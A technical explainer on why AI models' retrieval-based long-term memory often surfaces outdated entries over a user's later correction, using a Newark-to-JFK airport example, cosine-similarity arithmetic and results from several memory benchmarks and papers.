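# When an assistant's old memories override a user's correction, and how to set memory priority

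## How an assistant stores and retrieves what a user has said

A large language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It writes each reply from the text in its prompt, and a new conversation starts with a fresh prompt. To provide long-term memory, assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use software that saves notes about the user during conversations. For a later request, the software fetches the notes that look relevant and adds them to the prompt, so a user who has mentioned being vegetarian doesn't have to repeat it.

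When a user changes their mind or spots a mistake, the assistant's memory store holds both the old note and the correction, a later statement that should replace it. To choose between them, most systems compare how close each note is in meaning to the user's new request. Sometimes the old note is closer, so the assistant uses information the user has already replaced.

Take a travel assistant. A user tells it, "I always fly from Newark, so book my flights from Newark." Some time later the same user writes, "No, use JFK from now on." Then, in a new conversation, comes the request: "Which airport should you book my flights from?" The right answer is JFK. Suppose the memory software scores the two notes against the request like this (the numbers are invented, here and wherever this example returns):

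| Memory entry | Text | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Old entry | "I always fly from Newark, so book my flights from Newark" | 0.86 |
| Correction | "No, use JFK from now on" | 0.78 |

A system that fetches only the best match will answer Newark.

### Writing a message into memory

A memory entry is a stored piece of text that the assistant can retrieve later, along with any date, source and type the system recorded for it. *Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to make one. The software splits the dialogue into windows by turn, session or topic. A language model with a fixed prompt then extracts the key facts from each window, and each fact becomes an entry.

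Mem0, a memory layer that developers add to their own assistants, is a typical product of this kind. If a user types "I prefer aisle seats", Mem0 stores "User prefers aisle seats". It first looks up related entries to avoid saving the same fact twice. It then computes the new entry's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Mem0 saves the text and its metadata in an ordinary database and the embedding in a vector database, which is built to find similar lists of numbers quickly.

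Extraction loses detail. Sun and colleagues measured how many words from the reference answers survived in the stored text, and found that extracted facts lost 14.5% more than the original dialogue did. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test of chat assistants' memory, compared storing whole exchanges with storing only summaries or facts. The compressed versions led to worse answers overall, though facts helped on questions that combine several sessions.

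Short corrections are hard to handle at this step. "No, use JFK from now on" doesn't mention flights, which came up in an earlier message. The extraction prompt in *DimMem* (2026) requires every memory to be one complete, self-contained sentence, so a good extractor would have to guess correctly what "use" refers to and write something like "User wants flights booked from JFK". According to *MemReader* (2026), systems that extract in a single pass struggle with missing references like this and with links across turns. The airport example avoids the problem by keeping the user's own words, which Mem0 also allows as an option.

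The steps so far have not changed the Newark entry, and many systems never will. Mem0's automatic extraction only adds entries. If a user reports moving from Austin to Seattle, the software can store Seattle without removing Austin, and the developer must call a separate update or delete operation to correct the old entry. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, tested twelve memory systems and found that those without a way to manage entries after storage returned outdated facts.

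### Reading it back

When the request arrives, the software computes an embedding for it too, usually with the same model, and compares that embedding with the stored ones. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is calculated by multiplying two embeddings position by position, adding up the products, and dividing by the two lengths multiplied together. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the request is (3, 4). Its length is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. An entry at (4, 3) also has length 5, and the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, so its score is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A second entry at (4, −3) gives 12 − 12 = 0, which means it is unrelated to the request by this measure. Doubling the first entry to (8, 6) leaves its score at 0.96, because only direction counts. A score of 1 means the directions are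 exactly the same.

Real embeddings are much longer. The *Memory configuration reference* for OpenClaw, an assistant that keeps its memory in text files, lists sizes of 768, 1,536 and 3,072 numbers for one of Google's embedding models. Nobody can read a meaning such as "airport" or "no longer true" from a single position in such a list.

The software then keeps the k highest-scoring entries, a method called top-k retrieval. Wu and colleagues mostly tested k at 5 and 10, while Sun and colleagues allowed up to 25. The software adds these entries to the prompt as a memory block, and the model answers using both the block and the request. Some designs also add information beyond the search results, such as the general portrait of the user and summary of past events in Zhong, Guo and colleagues' *MemoryBank* (2023).

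The airport failure changes a good deal with k. With k = 1, the block contains only the Newark entry, so even a perfect model has no information about JFK. With k = 5, the block probably contains both entries, with Newark first, and the model has to work out which one is current.

Some assistants search memory by keyword as well as by meaning. Embeddings let "gateway host" match "the machine running OpenClaw", but they are less dependable than keyword search for exact strings such as names, error codes and order numbers. The standard keyword formula, BM25, scores an entry by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight. Hybrid search runs both searches and merges the scores. OpenClaw's default weights are 0.7 for the embedding score and 0.3 for the keyword score, so in a simple weighted sum, an entry with an embedding score of 0.80 and a keyword score of 0.50 would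 get 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71. Because the two kinds of score use different scales, OpenSearch's *Hybrid Search Agentic Memory API* rescales each set before averaging them.

None of this rescues the JFK correction. The request names neither airport, so there is no rare word for a keyword search to catch.

### From document search to personal memory

This method began as a way to look things up in documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, fetched the 5 or 10 that best matched a question, and joined each to the question before the model wrote its answer. They could update the system by replacing the whole index with a newer one. In 2023 several groups applied the idea to a model's own history. *Generative Agents* (2023) gave each of 25 simulated townspeople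 a running record of what they had observed, and retrieved from it to decide what they did next. MemoryBank did something similar for a companion chatbot, and Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, let the model move text in and out of its own prompt. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has drawn on all of a user's past conversations as well as the memories it was asked to save, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

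Using retrieval to remember people instead of search documents changed the problem more than the code. Zhou and colleagues describe retrieval-augmented generation as typically read-only, meaning that it fetches from a fixed collection and never writes back. But an assistant's memory grows with every conversation, and the person it describes keeps changing.

### One index, many kinds of text

A mixed index is a single searchable store of different kinds of entries: what the user stated, what the user corrected, summaries, documents, and the assistant's own inferences. MemoryBank puts conversation turns and event summaries in one index. In *Generative Agents*, the characters' "reflections", conclusions the model drew from earlier memories, are stored in the same record as direct observations and retrieved by the same searches. OpenClaw lets users add folders of documents to the notes it searches,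 and they can opt in to including transcripts of past sessions.

Builders do this because it is easy and because one search can then cover everything. An embedding model accepts any text, so nobody has to predict whether an answer will turn up in an old message or an uploaded itinerary. Structured databases can answer more precise questions, but someone has to design the structure first, as the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The same survey finds that production systems usually combine several kinds of store, though another review, *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), ranks vector storage as the dominant approach.

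When an assistant retrieves memories by similarity, all the stored entries compete with one another. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in the IBM technical report *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, describe a programmer whose coding agent stored the preference "always target Java 11" months ago. A week of wordy logs from the agent's own tools can push that line out of the results, even though it is still stored. They also observe that a surrounding system may treat facts, preferences, policies and obsolete leftovers alike, as chunks of text. Users, agents and organisations may all have written to the store, which sets no order of precedence among them.

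A plain similarity search uses neither date nor authority, though both may be on record. Systems commonly save a timestamp with each entry, but cosine similarity compares only two embeddings. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives the example of a cancer patient whose record contains an old treatment and the current one. When a clinician asks for the patient's current status, both treatments score 0.8. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, a test built from facts that changed over time, explains more generally that every version of a fact matches the person or thing named in the question, so the retriever has no basis for ranking the latest first. The search ignores authority too. If the assistant once wrote "User flies from Newark" in a summary for itself, the search gives the user's own correction no priority over that line.

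*Generative Agents* combined similarity with scores for recency and importance, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use that scheme. In practice, the use of recency seems less consistent. Wu and colleagues marked seven of the nine earlier systems they compared as taking no account of time. OpenClaw's recency weighting was off by default in mid-2026, but according to the newer *Memory search* page, it is now on.

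### Where the correction is, and what kind it is

Just after a user types "No, use JFK from now on", the assistant doesn't need to retrieve the correction, because the conversation is still going and the sentence is in the prompt. Packer and colleagues distinguish main context, which is whatever is in the prompt now, from external context, which the software must fetch before the model can use it. A correction starts in main context and ends up in external context.

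A message can leave the prompt before the conversation ends. When MemGPT's prompt fills up, the software replaces a batch of older messages (for example, half of them) with a summary. The originals stay in storage, but they return to the prompt only if a search retrieves them. A correction can also be missing from both the prompt and the store for a time. The system in *Thinking Ahead* (2026) updates its memory once every few sessions to limit cost. If a user corrects the airport on Monday and asks about it in a new conversation on Tuesday, the store may still contain the Newark entry but not the correction.

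A test of an assistant's memory needs to ask its question in a new conversation, because a question asked straight after the correction only tests whether the model can read its own prompt. When Wu and colleagues had people test ChatGPT and another commercial assistant, Coze, the testers went through the sessions one at a time and asked the final question in a new one.

A correction can replace a fact that used to be true, or one that was wrong from the start because the user misspoke or the software extracted the wrong thing. The research is mostly about the first kind. "Knowledge updates" in LongMemEval are changes in the user's personal information, and StaleBench uses 892 real facts that changed, such as which team a player belongs to.

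The phrase "from now on" shows that the airport correction is also a change. Newark was the right answer until then, so the old entry should get an end date. It is still good evidence if the user asks which airport last year's trips were booked from. If the user had instead written "I never said Newark, I said JFK", the entry would be wrong for every date, and so would anything the assistant had concluded from it. The assistant should then stop using the entry as evidence about the user.

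## Why an older entry can outrank the correction

In the airport example, the Newark entry outscores the JFK correction by 0.86 to 0.78. Four things commonly cause this kind of ranking: the correction is too short to show what it is about, the two entries differ by a single value, the store holds many copies of the old fact, or the user's question mentions the old fact. A single failure can involve several of these.

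### The correction leaves out the request's words

The request is "Which airport should you book my flights from?" The old entry contains the exact phrase "book my flights from". The correction, "No, use JFK from now on", shares only the word "from", which it uses to refer to time. An embedding model has probably learned that JFK is an airport, so the correction still scores fairly high, but the old entry scores higher because it repeats a whole phrase from the request.

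People tend to state a fact in full the first time and shorten it afterwards, because the rest is clear from the conversation. The oldest entry on a subject therefore often has the best wording for search. Murshed measured this effect in StaleBench. In the basic version of the test, every stored statement gives its subject's full name, such as "Marcelo Ebrard". In the hardest version, only the first statement does, and later ones use a short form such as "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard". Embedding search ranked the current statement first for 46.4% of questions in the basic version but only 11.1% in the hardest. For BM25, the keyword formula, the share fell from 40.0% to 6.2%.

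Those falls combine two kinds of error, because the top result could be an old version of the right fact or a statement about something else. Murshed also tested an idealised store that kept only the latest version of each fact, which rules out the first kind of error. The share of questions with the current version on top still dropped from 98% to about 83% when the later statements used short names.

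The usual rankings of embedding models are a poor guide to choosing one that might fix this. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LMEB*, tested 30 embedding models on 193 tasks that involve finding memories, many of them fragmentary or dependent on context. The models' scores correlated only weakly with their scores on a standard test of document retrieval. Larger models did not always score higher either. On memories of dialogue, one model with 4 billion parameters scored 43.6 out of 100, while another with 33 million scored 47.8. Testing candidate models on a few dozen real corrections from the application is a better way to choose.

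Storing the correction as a full sentence, such as "User flies from JFK", removes its handicap but doesn't put it ahead.

### Only one value has changed

Suppose the software has rewritten both messages and stored them as "User flies from Newark" and "User flies from JFK". The request names neither airport, so the entries might score 0.84 and 0.83, and either one could get the higher score.

StaleBench's basic version is close to this situation, since every statement about a fact names its subject in full. Embedding search put an outdated version of the fact first for 53.0% of the questions, and BM25 did so for 59.2%. The store held about two versions of each fact on average, so picking one at random would have worked about as well.

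Embedding models often fail to place sentences with conflicting meanings far apart. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took pairs of sentences that people had already rated for similarity and added a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair. When people had rated a pair as roughly equivalent, the models placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in 51.6% of cases, on average. With near-perfect paraphrases, they still failed to place the paraphrase closer in about 23% of cases. For the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", one model gave the paraphrase a similarity score of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a single example of the same pattern with a different model. Adding two harmless words to a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original,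 while negating it gave 0.98.

So if a user writes "I no longer fly from Newark", the new entry will probably lie very close to the one it cancels.

Numbers cause a similar problem. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), Deng, Duan and colleagues gave 13 embedding models 1,000 financial questions, each with two possible answers that differed only in a number. One question was who owns over 15% of a company, and the possible answers were that an investor called Alice owns 20% or that she owns 5%. The models scored the right answer higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test is demanding, because a model has to capture which number is larger as well as detect that they differ, but the result suggests that changing a price, dose or meeting time has little dependable effect on ranking.

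An embedding model has no way to rank JFK first, because neither sentence contains the information that JFK came later. This would be true even if the model could tell the two airports apart perfectly. It may well separate Newark from JFK more clearly than 20% from 5%, since airport names are neither negations nor numbers.

Embedding models can be trained to separate texts that differ by a small edit, but this can make them worse at general search. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of four models. They trained one version on ordinary pairs of questions and passages. They trained the other on those pairs and on sentences whose meaning a small edit had changed, so that it would push the edited sentences away from the originals. The second version became better at separating negated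 sentences, but its score on a general search benchmark fell by 8–9% for three of the models and by 40% for the fourth. The researchers, who work at the database company Redis, think the conflict is built in, because a single list of numbers has to keep texts on the same topic close together, which makes it hard to also push apart two texts that differ by one word. They recommend using embeddings to find candidates and a second model, which compares the texts word by word, to check them.

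### Why a similarity threshold cannot spot a correction

The same closeness prevents an obvious fix from working. Before saving a new entry, the software could compare it with the stored ones, skip it as a presumed restatement if the similarity is above some threshold, and otherwise treat it as new information. This would work only if restatements scored higher than corrections.

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, checked whether they do, using 98 pairs of facts labelled by how the second relates to the first:

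| Relation to the first fact | Pairs | Average similarity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate: restates it | 32 | 0.800 | 0.489 | 1.000 |
| Contradiction: gives a different value | 22 | 0.812 | 0.534 | 1.000 |
| Merge: closely related, could be combined with it | 22 | 0.938 | 0.884 | 0.986 |
| Novel: a different fact | 22 | 0.477 | 0.408 | 0.615 |

On average, contradictions were slightly closer to the original than duplicates were. This can happen because people often reword a fact when they restate it. "Newark is the user's usual departure airport" means the same as "User flies from Newark" but changes most of the words, while "User flies from JFK" contradicts it by changing only one.

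Yadav summarises the overlap with AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen duplicate scores higher than a randomly chosen pair of another kind. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The result was 0.59. Yadav's abstract describes this as the figure for contradictions against duplicates, but the calculation compared duplicates with all 66 other pairs, including the novel facts, which are easy to tell apart from duplicates. Judging from the published numbers, the value for duplicates against contradictions alone would be close to 0.5.

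The rule's precision, the share of pairs above the threshold that really are duplicates, peaked at 0.667 with a threshold of 0.98. Fifteen pairs scored that high, and ten of them were duplicates. The rule missed the other 22 duplicates. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 caught only three more and let in so many other pairs that precision fell to 0.28, worse than picking pairs at random. Yadav wanted a precision of at least 0.95 before letting software act on the result automatically.

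The highest threshold tested was 0.98, so a stricter one might do a little better. But at least one contradiction scored 1.000, so any threshold that accepts even one duplicate would also accept that contradiction.

In the airport example, suppose "User flies from JFK" has a similarity of 0.93 to the stored Newark entry, and the reworded restatement has 0.80. With a threshold of 0.90, the software gets both wrong, skipping the JFK correction as a duplicate and saving the restatement as a new fact. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 makes it skip both, and raising it to 0.95 makes it save both. No threshold saves the correction and skips the restatement, because the correction has the higher score.

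The test used only 22 contradictions and one embedding model, and the difference between 0.812 and 0.800 is too small to mean much. Yadav also sells a memory product, MemStrata, whose main selling point is that it doesn't rely on similarity to detect changed facts. But the conclusion doesn't require contradictions to score higher than duplicates, only that their scores overlap heavily. Cao's and Ralev's groups, which had no memory product to sell, found much the same weakness in other models.

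### The store holds many copies of the old fact

By the time a user corrects a fact, the assistant may have been using it for months. It may have saved a note after each booking, a summary of the user's habits, and a record of its own replies. The correction arrives once. With one Newark entry in the store, fetching five entries instead of one was enough to bring JFK into the memory block. With several, it may not be:

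| Rank | Memory entry | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I always fly from Newark, so book my flights from Newark" | 0.86 |
| 2 | "User books flights from Newark" | 0.85 |
| 3 | "Booked the user's flight from Newark to Denver" | 0.83 |
| 4 | "Booked the user's flight from Newark to Chicago" | 0.82 |
| 5 | "User's home airport is Newark" | 0.80 |
| 6 | "No, use JFK from now on" | 0.78 |

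With k = 5, the model receives five entries that all point to Newark and no sign that anything has changed. All five come from one thing the user said, but they look like separate pieces of evidence. Two of them are accurate records of past trips, so the software can't simply delete everything that mentions Newark.

Software that checks for duplicates before saving will miss many of these copies. In Yadav's sample, 22 of the 32 duplicates scored below 0.84, so a check with a threshold of 0.90 would have stored those 22 as new facts.

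In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the copies matter. They planted a wrong answer in the assistant's memory for each of 190 questions, then created three versions of the memory. In the first, the wrong answer was only stored. In the second, the system also retrieved it six times. In the third, the system also saved a new entry based on it after each retrieval. The researchers then gave all three versions the same correction and asked the question again. They repeated this with four memory systems, including Mem0.

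Retrieval alone made no difference, since the assistant answered 98.4% of the questions correctly in both of the first two versions and never gave the old answer. In the third, accuracy fell to between 64% and 68%, depending on the memory system, and the assistant gave the old answer to about a fifth of the questions. The score for how well the correction came through fell from 1.000 to 0.797 in three of the systems and to 0.688 in the fourth.

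Li and colleagues ran 30 more searches after the correction without saving anything new, and the old answer's share of the results stayed almost the same throughout. Copies of the old answer keep their rank until something removes them or other entries outrank them.

The experiment shows the effect copies can have, but not how often it occurs in normal use. The planted answers were artificial, and in the examples that Li and colleagues print, the old entries quote the test question in full, so they match it unusually well. Builders can still use the finding that reading an old memory repeatedly doesn't strengthen it, but each time an assistant saves its own conclusions as new entries, it adds to the entries competing with any future correction.

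### The question mentions the old fact

The earlier requests named neither airport, but the user might also ask, "How early should I leave for Newark on Friday?" Because this request names the old airport, both embedding search and keyword search will favour entries about Newark. The user may have forgotten about the change, or may be on a trip booked before it. The search can't distinguish these cases and returns the Newark entries in both.

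Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, show how strongly the wording of a question affects the ranking. Their benchmark describes everyday situations in which a later message makes an earlier fact out of date without mentioning it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later reports a broken leg. The researchers asked three kinds of question about each situation and recorded which piece of evidence LightMem, a memory system for language models, ranked first:

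| Kind of question | Example | Old evidence first | New evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about the old fact | "does the user still commute by cycling?" | 88.2% | 5.2% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | A request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides daily | 84.5% | 7.5% |
| Mentions neither fact | "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?" | 25.5% | 20.2% |

LightMem built its memory once for each situation and answered all three questions from it, so the stored entries were the same in every row and only the wording of the question changed. The first two kinds of question mention cycling, as does the old entry, but the message about the broken leg doesn't.

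The first row is perhaps the most surprising, because the question is whether the old fact is still true. A person would read "still" as a sign of doubt, but the rest of the sentence is about cycling to work, so the word affects a similarity search as little as "not" did in Cao's tests.

When the question didn't mention the old fact, the old evidence lost most of its advantage, but the new evidence gained much less than the old evidence lost. In the remaining 54% of cases, something else ranked first. The first cause applies here too, because a message about a broken leg shares few words with a request for a commute plan. LightMem's top 20 results included the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that mentioned the old fact and 67.8% of those that didn't. A system that fetched only a few entries would have missed it more often.

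These figures come from one memory system, and they cover only changes that the user never states outright. An explicit correction such as "use JFK from now on" might do better, though a question that names Newark poses the same problem.

The wording also matters when checking an assistant's memory. "Am I still flying from Newark?" is a natural way to check a correction, but it favours the old entry. An assistant can answer "Did you switch me to JFK?" correctly and still book the next flight from Newark, because that question favours the correction. A neutral question, such as "Which airport should you book my flights from?", is a better test of what the assistant will do.

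### How often search returns both versions

A search often returns both the old and new versions of a fact. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, built simulated stores of personal facts, such as the time of a regular meeting, and deliberately revised 80% of the facts over time. The software could fetch up to six entries for each of 1,200 requests. When the search took account of who was in the conversation but did not filter out replaced facts, 78–80% of requests returned an outdated value. The current value was almost always returned too. Since 80% of the facts had been revised, the search seems to have returned an old value nearly every time one existed. A store in which most facts never change would return fewer outdated values.

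Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, studied the same problem with documents. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and built a search engine containing both the old and the new versions of the articles. They then tested it with 10,000 questions about the current facts. The table shows how often the top five results included at least one current text and at least one outdated text:

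| Search method | Current text in top 5 | Outdated text in top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, ignoring dates | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Keyword search, favouring newer documents | 70.2% | 49.5% |
| Embedding model (BGE-M3) | 73.1% | 55.1% |
| The same embedding model with a reranker | 77.5% | 56.8% |

The first two rows count whole documents and the last two count passages. Ouyang and colleagues favoured newer documents by default, so the lower figures for outdated text in the last two rows don't mean that the model's embeddings distinguish old text from new.

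Without dates, the search engine found outdated documents slightly more often than current ones. Favouring newer documents cut outdated results by 39 percentage points, but it also cut current ones by 17 points, and about half the searches still returned something out of date. The outdated documents in this test are earlier versions of the same articles, so the old and current texts are more alike than most texts on the web. Ouyang and colleagues list this similarity as a limitation, but it is fairly realistic for an assistant's memory, since a user's old and new statements about one fact are often nearly the same sentence.

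The last row shows the effect of improving the search by adding a reranker, a second model that compares the request with each result and scores the match again. The reranker raised the rate for current passages by about 4 points and the rate for outdated passages by about 2. Both rose because it was better at finding text about the right subject, which included the outdated passages.

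## Recognising the failure and measuring it

An outdated entry in the memory block doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, and an assistant can give an outdated answer because the software never stored the correction. To tell these cases apart, a builder has to compare the assistant's reply with the memory block the model received.

### What the user sees

Sometimes the assistant states the old value. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the errors of their own memory system, which stores memories as a graph of linked people, things and events. In one test, a user asked how many stars they needed to reach the gold level in the Starbucks app. The search ranked the updated figure of 120 first and the old figure of 125 third, but the model answered 125.

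The error is harder to notice when the user's question contains the old fact. If the user asks, "How early should I leave for Newark on Friday?", the assistant may suggest a departure time without mentioning that it now books the user's flights from JFK. The user may have booked Friday's trip before that change, so the assistant should check the booking or ask.

Old facts can also shape advice without appearing in it. A user who asks what time to set an alarm for an early flight may get a time based on the drive to Newark, in a reply that doesn't name the airport. Searching the assistant's replies for "Newark" would miss this error.

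Another symptom is that the model answers "I don't know" when the answer is available. One question in the SAGE audit was about a person's current monthly income. The second-ranked entry recorded a change from $7,000 to $8,000, yet the model answered that the income was unknown.

A correction may also work for one conversation and then stop working. The assistant confirms the switch to JFK and books a flight from there, but a week later it offers Newark again. It got the first booking right because the correction was still in the prompt. If it offers Newark in every new conversation, the software probably never stored the correction or always ranks it too low. If it offers Newark only for some requests, the correction probably ranks near the cut-off for the memory block, and whether it is included depends on how each request is worded.

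Preparing the memory block in advance to save time can cause a shorter lapse. Deng and Sinchaisri tested blocks prepared just before a fact's latest revision, and every one contained the old value.

### Finding the stage that failed

The reply "Your flights leave from Newark" can come from a correction the software never stored, one the search didn't find, or one the model ignored. With a log of each request, its memory block and the reply, four checks will usually locate the fault:

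| Check | How to do it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software store the correction? | List the user's entries directly, without a similarity search | If it is missing, extraction dropped it or hasn't run yet |
| Did the search retrieve it? | Read the logged memory block | If it is stored but not in the block, the search ranked it too low or a filter removed it |
| Was the old value in the block too? | Read the same block | If the old value was there alone, the model had no way to know about JFK |
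| Which value did the answer use? | Read the reply, including any advice in it | If both values were there and the answer used Newark, the model chose wrongly |

The first check takes some care, because a correction can be stored in a useless form. "User mentioned JFK" names the right airport but omits that flights should leave from it. For the second check, repeating the search with a larger k shows how far down the correction ranks. In the earlier example with five Newark entries, the correction ranked sixth, so the search missed it at k = 5 but would have returned it at k = 6.

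In the SAGE audit, Wang and colleagues followed a similar sequence and assigned each error to the first stage that failed. This gives every error a single cause, but it can hide a second fault. If the search misses the JFK entry and the model would have ignored it anyway, this method records only a search failure, even though fixing the search wouldn't correct the answer.

Replacing one stage at a time with a perfect version avoids this problem. *SubtleMemory* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,522 questions that depend on how several memories relate to one another. In one run, the model received the original conversations containing the evidence, which bypasses both storage and search. In another, it received the entries that each memory system had stored from those conversations, which bypasses only the search. If the model answers correctly from the conversations but not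 from the stored entries, storage lost needed information. If it answers correctly from the stored entries but not in normal use, the error comes from the search.

Some questions involved several similar memories, and the one that applied depended on timing. GPT-5.4 answered 95.5% of these correctly when given the original conversations, but only 81.3% when Mem0 supplied the memories, so most of the errors with Mem0 arose before the model began to answer. GPT-5.4 did much worse when two memories conflicted and nothing settled which was right. It should then have recognised the conflict and dealt with the uncertainty, but it did so in only 68.7% of cases, even with the original conversations in its prompt. An airport correction stored without a date, and without the words "from now on", leaves the model with this kind of unresolved conflict.

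### Measuring the memory block

Deng and Sinchaisri define several measures that apply to the memory block before the model writes anything. For a single request, each is either 1 or 0:

- Current-value recall is 1 if the block contains the current value of the requested fact, for the right person.
- Stale exposure is 1 if the block contains a replaced value of that fact, for the right person.
- Misattribution is 1 if the block contains the value for someone else with the same name.
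- Clean retrieval is 1 if the block contains the current value and has neither of the two errors.

Clean retrieval can therefore be written as a product:

clean retrieval = current-value recall × (1 − stale exposure) × (1 − misattribution)

If the store holds no answer, clean retrieval is 1 only when the block contains no value of the requested kind for anyone with that name. Averaging each measure over many requests gives a percentage. Here are four possible blocks for the airport question:

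| Airports in the memory block | Current-value recall | Stale exposure | Clean retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFK only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| JFK and Newark | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Newark only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Recall alone can make a memory system look safer than it is. When Deng and Sinchaisri used a store that kept replaced values searchable, 95.0% of the memory blocks contained the current value, but 70.3% contained a replaced value. Only 24.7% were clean, meaning they had the current value and no replaced one. Most facts in their test had changed. They estimate that if 70% of the facts had never changed, 60.3% of the blocks would have been clean.

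The stale-answer rate is the share of replies that treat a replaced value as current. It is usually lower than stale exposure, because a model that sees both values often uses the current one. In a run of 240 requests, 154 blocks contained a replaced value. A model with 7 billion parameters repeated the replaced value in 45 replies (29% of the exposed requests), and a model with 3 billion did so in 67 (44%).

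Whether a model repeats a replaced value depends largely on whether the block also contains the current one. When Deng and Sinchaisri delivered some messages out of order, 13.3% of blocks contained a replaced value, often without the current one, and the larger model repeated a replaced value in 13.3% of its replies. They also introduced occasional errors in matching revisions to the facts they replaced. This put a replaced value in 18.3% of blocks, usually beside the current one, and the larger model repeated it in only 4.2% of replies. A stronger model would probably choose better between the two values, but only if the block contains both.

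Deng and Sinchaisri detected replaced values by matching text. That method would count "Changed from Newark to JFK in March" as stale exposure, although it may be the most useful entry the model could receive. A builder who wants to keep history in the memory block should count clearly labelled old values separately. The test also has to define the right value for each question, because for a question about last year's flights, the right value is Newark.

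### How refusals hide stale answers

An assistant can have a low stale-answer rate because it uses the current value or because it often declines to answer. Yadav tested ordinary similarity search on software facts that had changed, first allowing the model to decline and then requiring an answer. The table shows how often it gave the old value:

| What changed | Declining allowed | Answer required |
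|---|---|---|
| Function names | 10% | 40% |
| Configuration settings | 5% | 35% |
| Versions of other software the program needs | 5% | 15% |
| Programming interfaces | 30% | 35% |

When the assistant could decline to answer, it gave almost no stale answers in the configuration test, but only 25% of its answers were correct. Yadav attributes the low accuracy to refusals. Each test had only 20 to 30 questions, so 5% is about one answer, but the stale rate rose in all four tests when the assistant had to answer. Forcing an answer is useful for diagnosis but a poor way to run an assistant. If the memory block doesn't show which airport is current, asking the user is better than guessing.

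Refusals also affect comparisons between systems. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, built LifecycleBench, a test with 516 questions about facts that may have changed, expired or stayed the same. They counted confabulations, false statements presented as fact, which include stale answers. FR-Bank is their own system:

| System | Correct | Declined | Confabulated, of all questions | Confabulated, of questions answered |
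|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR-Bank | 31.2% | 42.1% | 13.0% | 22.4% |
| Mem0 | 18.6% | 28.7% | 32.2% | 45.1% |
| MemoryOS | 13.2% | 54.8% | 18.4% | 40.8% |

MemoryOS has a much lower stale-answer rate than Mem0 across all questions, but the rates are close when only the questions each system answered are counted. MemoryOS also gave fewer correct answers. A stale-answer rate is hard to interpret without the shares of correct answers and refusals.

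### STALE's scores when nobody announces the change

Chao and colleagues recorded what LightMem's search ranked first and also scored the answers. STALE has 400 scenarios, each with the three kinds of question described earlier, for a total of 1,200 questions. In some scenarios, the old and new messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change to one fact affects another, like the broken leg that interrupts a daily cycle commute.

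Language models wrote the messages and rejected pairs that gave the change away, and human experts reviewed and edited the results. The researchers then expanded each message into a conversation and placed it among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They asked the three questions separately so that none could reveal the answer to another. To pass, a reply had to show awareness of the change. A language model marked the replies and agreed with human markers 95.8% of the time.

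In each pair of scores below, the first is for changes to the same fact and the second is for knock-on changes:

| System | Asks directly about the old fact | Takes the old fact for granted | Mentions neither fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
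| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17.0% / 3.5% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 22.0% / 6.5% | 8.3% |

The three general models had the conversation history in their prompts, so search did not cause their failures. Gemini recognised the change 92% of the time when asked directly about a fact that had changed, but only 30% of the time when the question was worded as if the old fact were still true. An assistant that correctly answers "Do I still fly from Newark?" may still plan a trip from Newark if the user's request implies that they fly from there.

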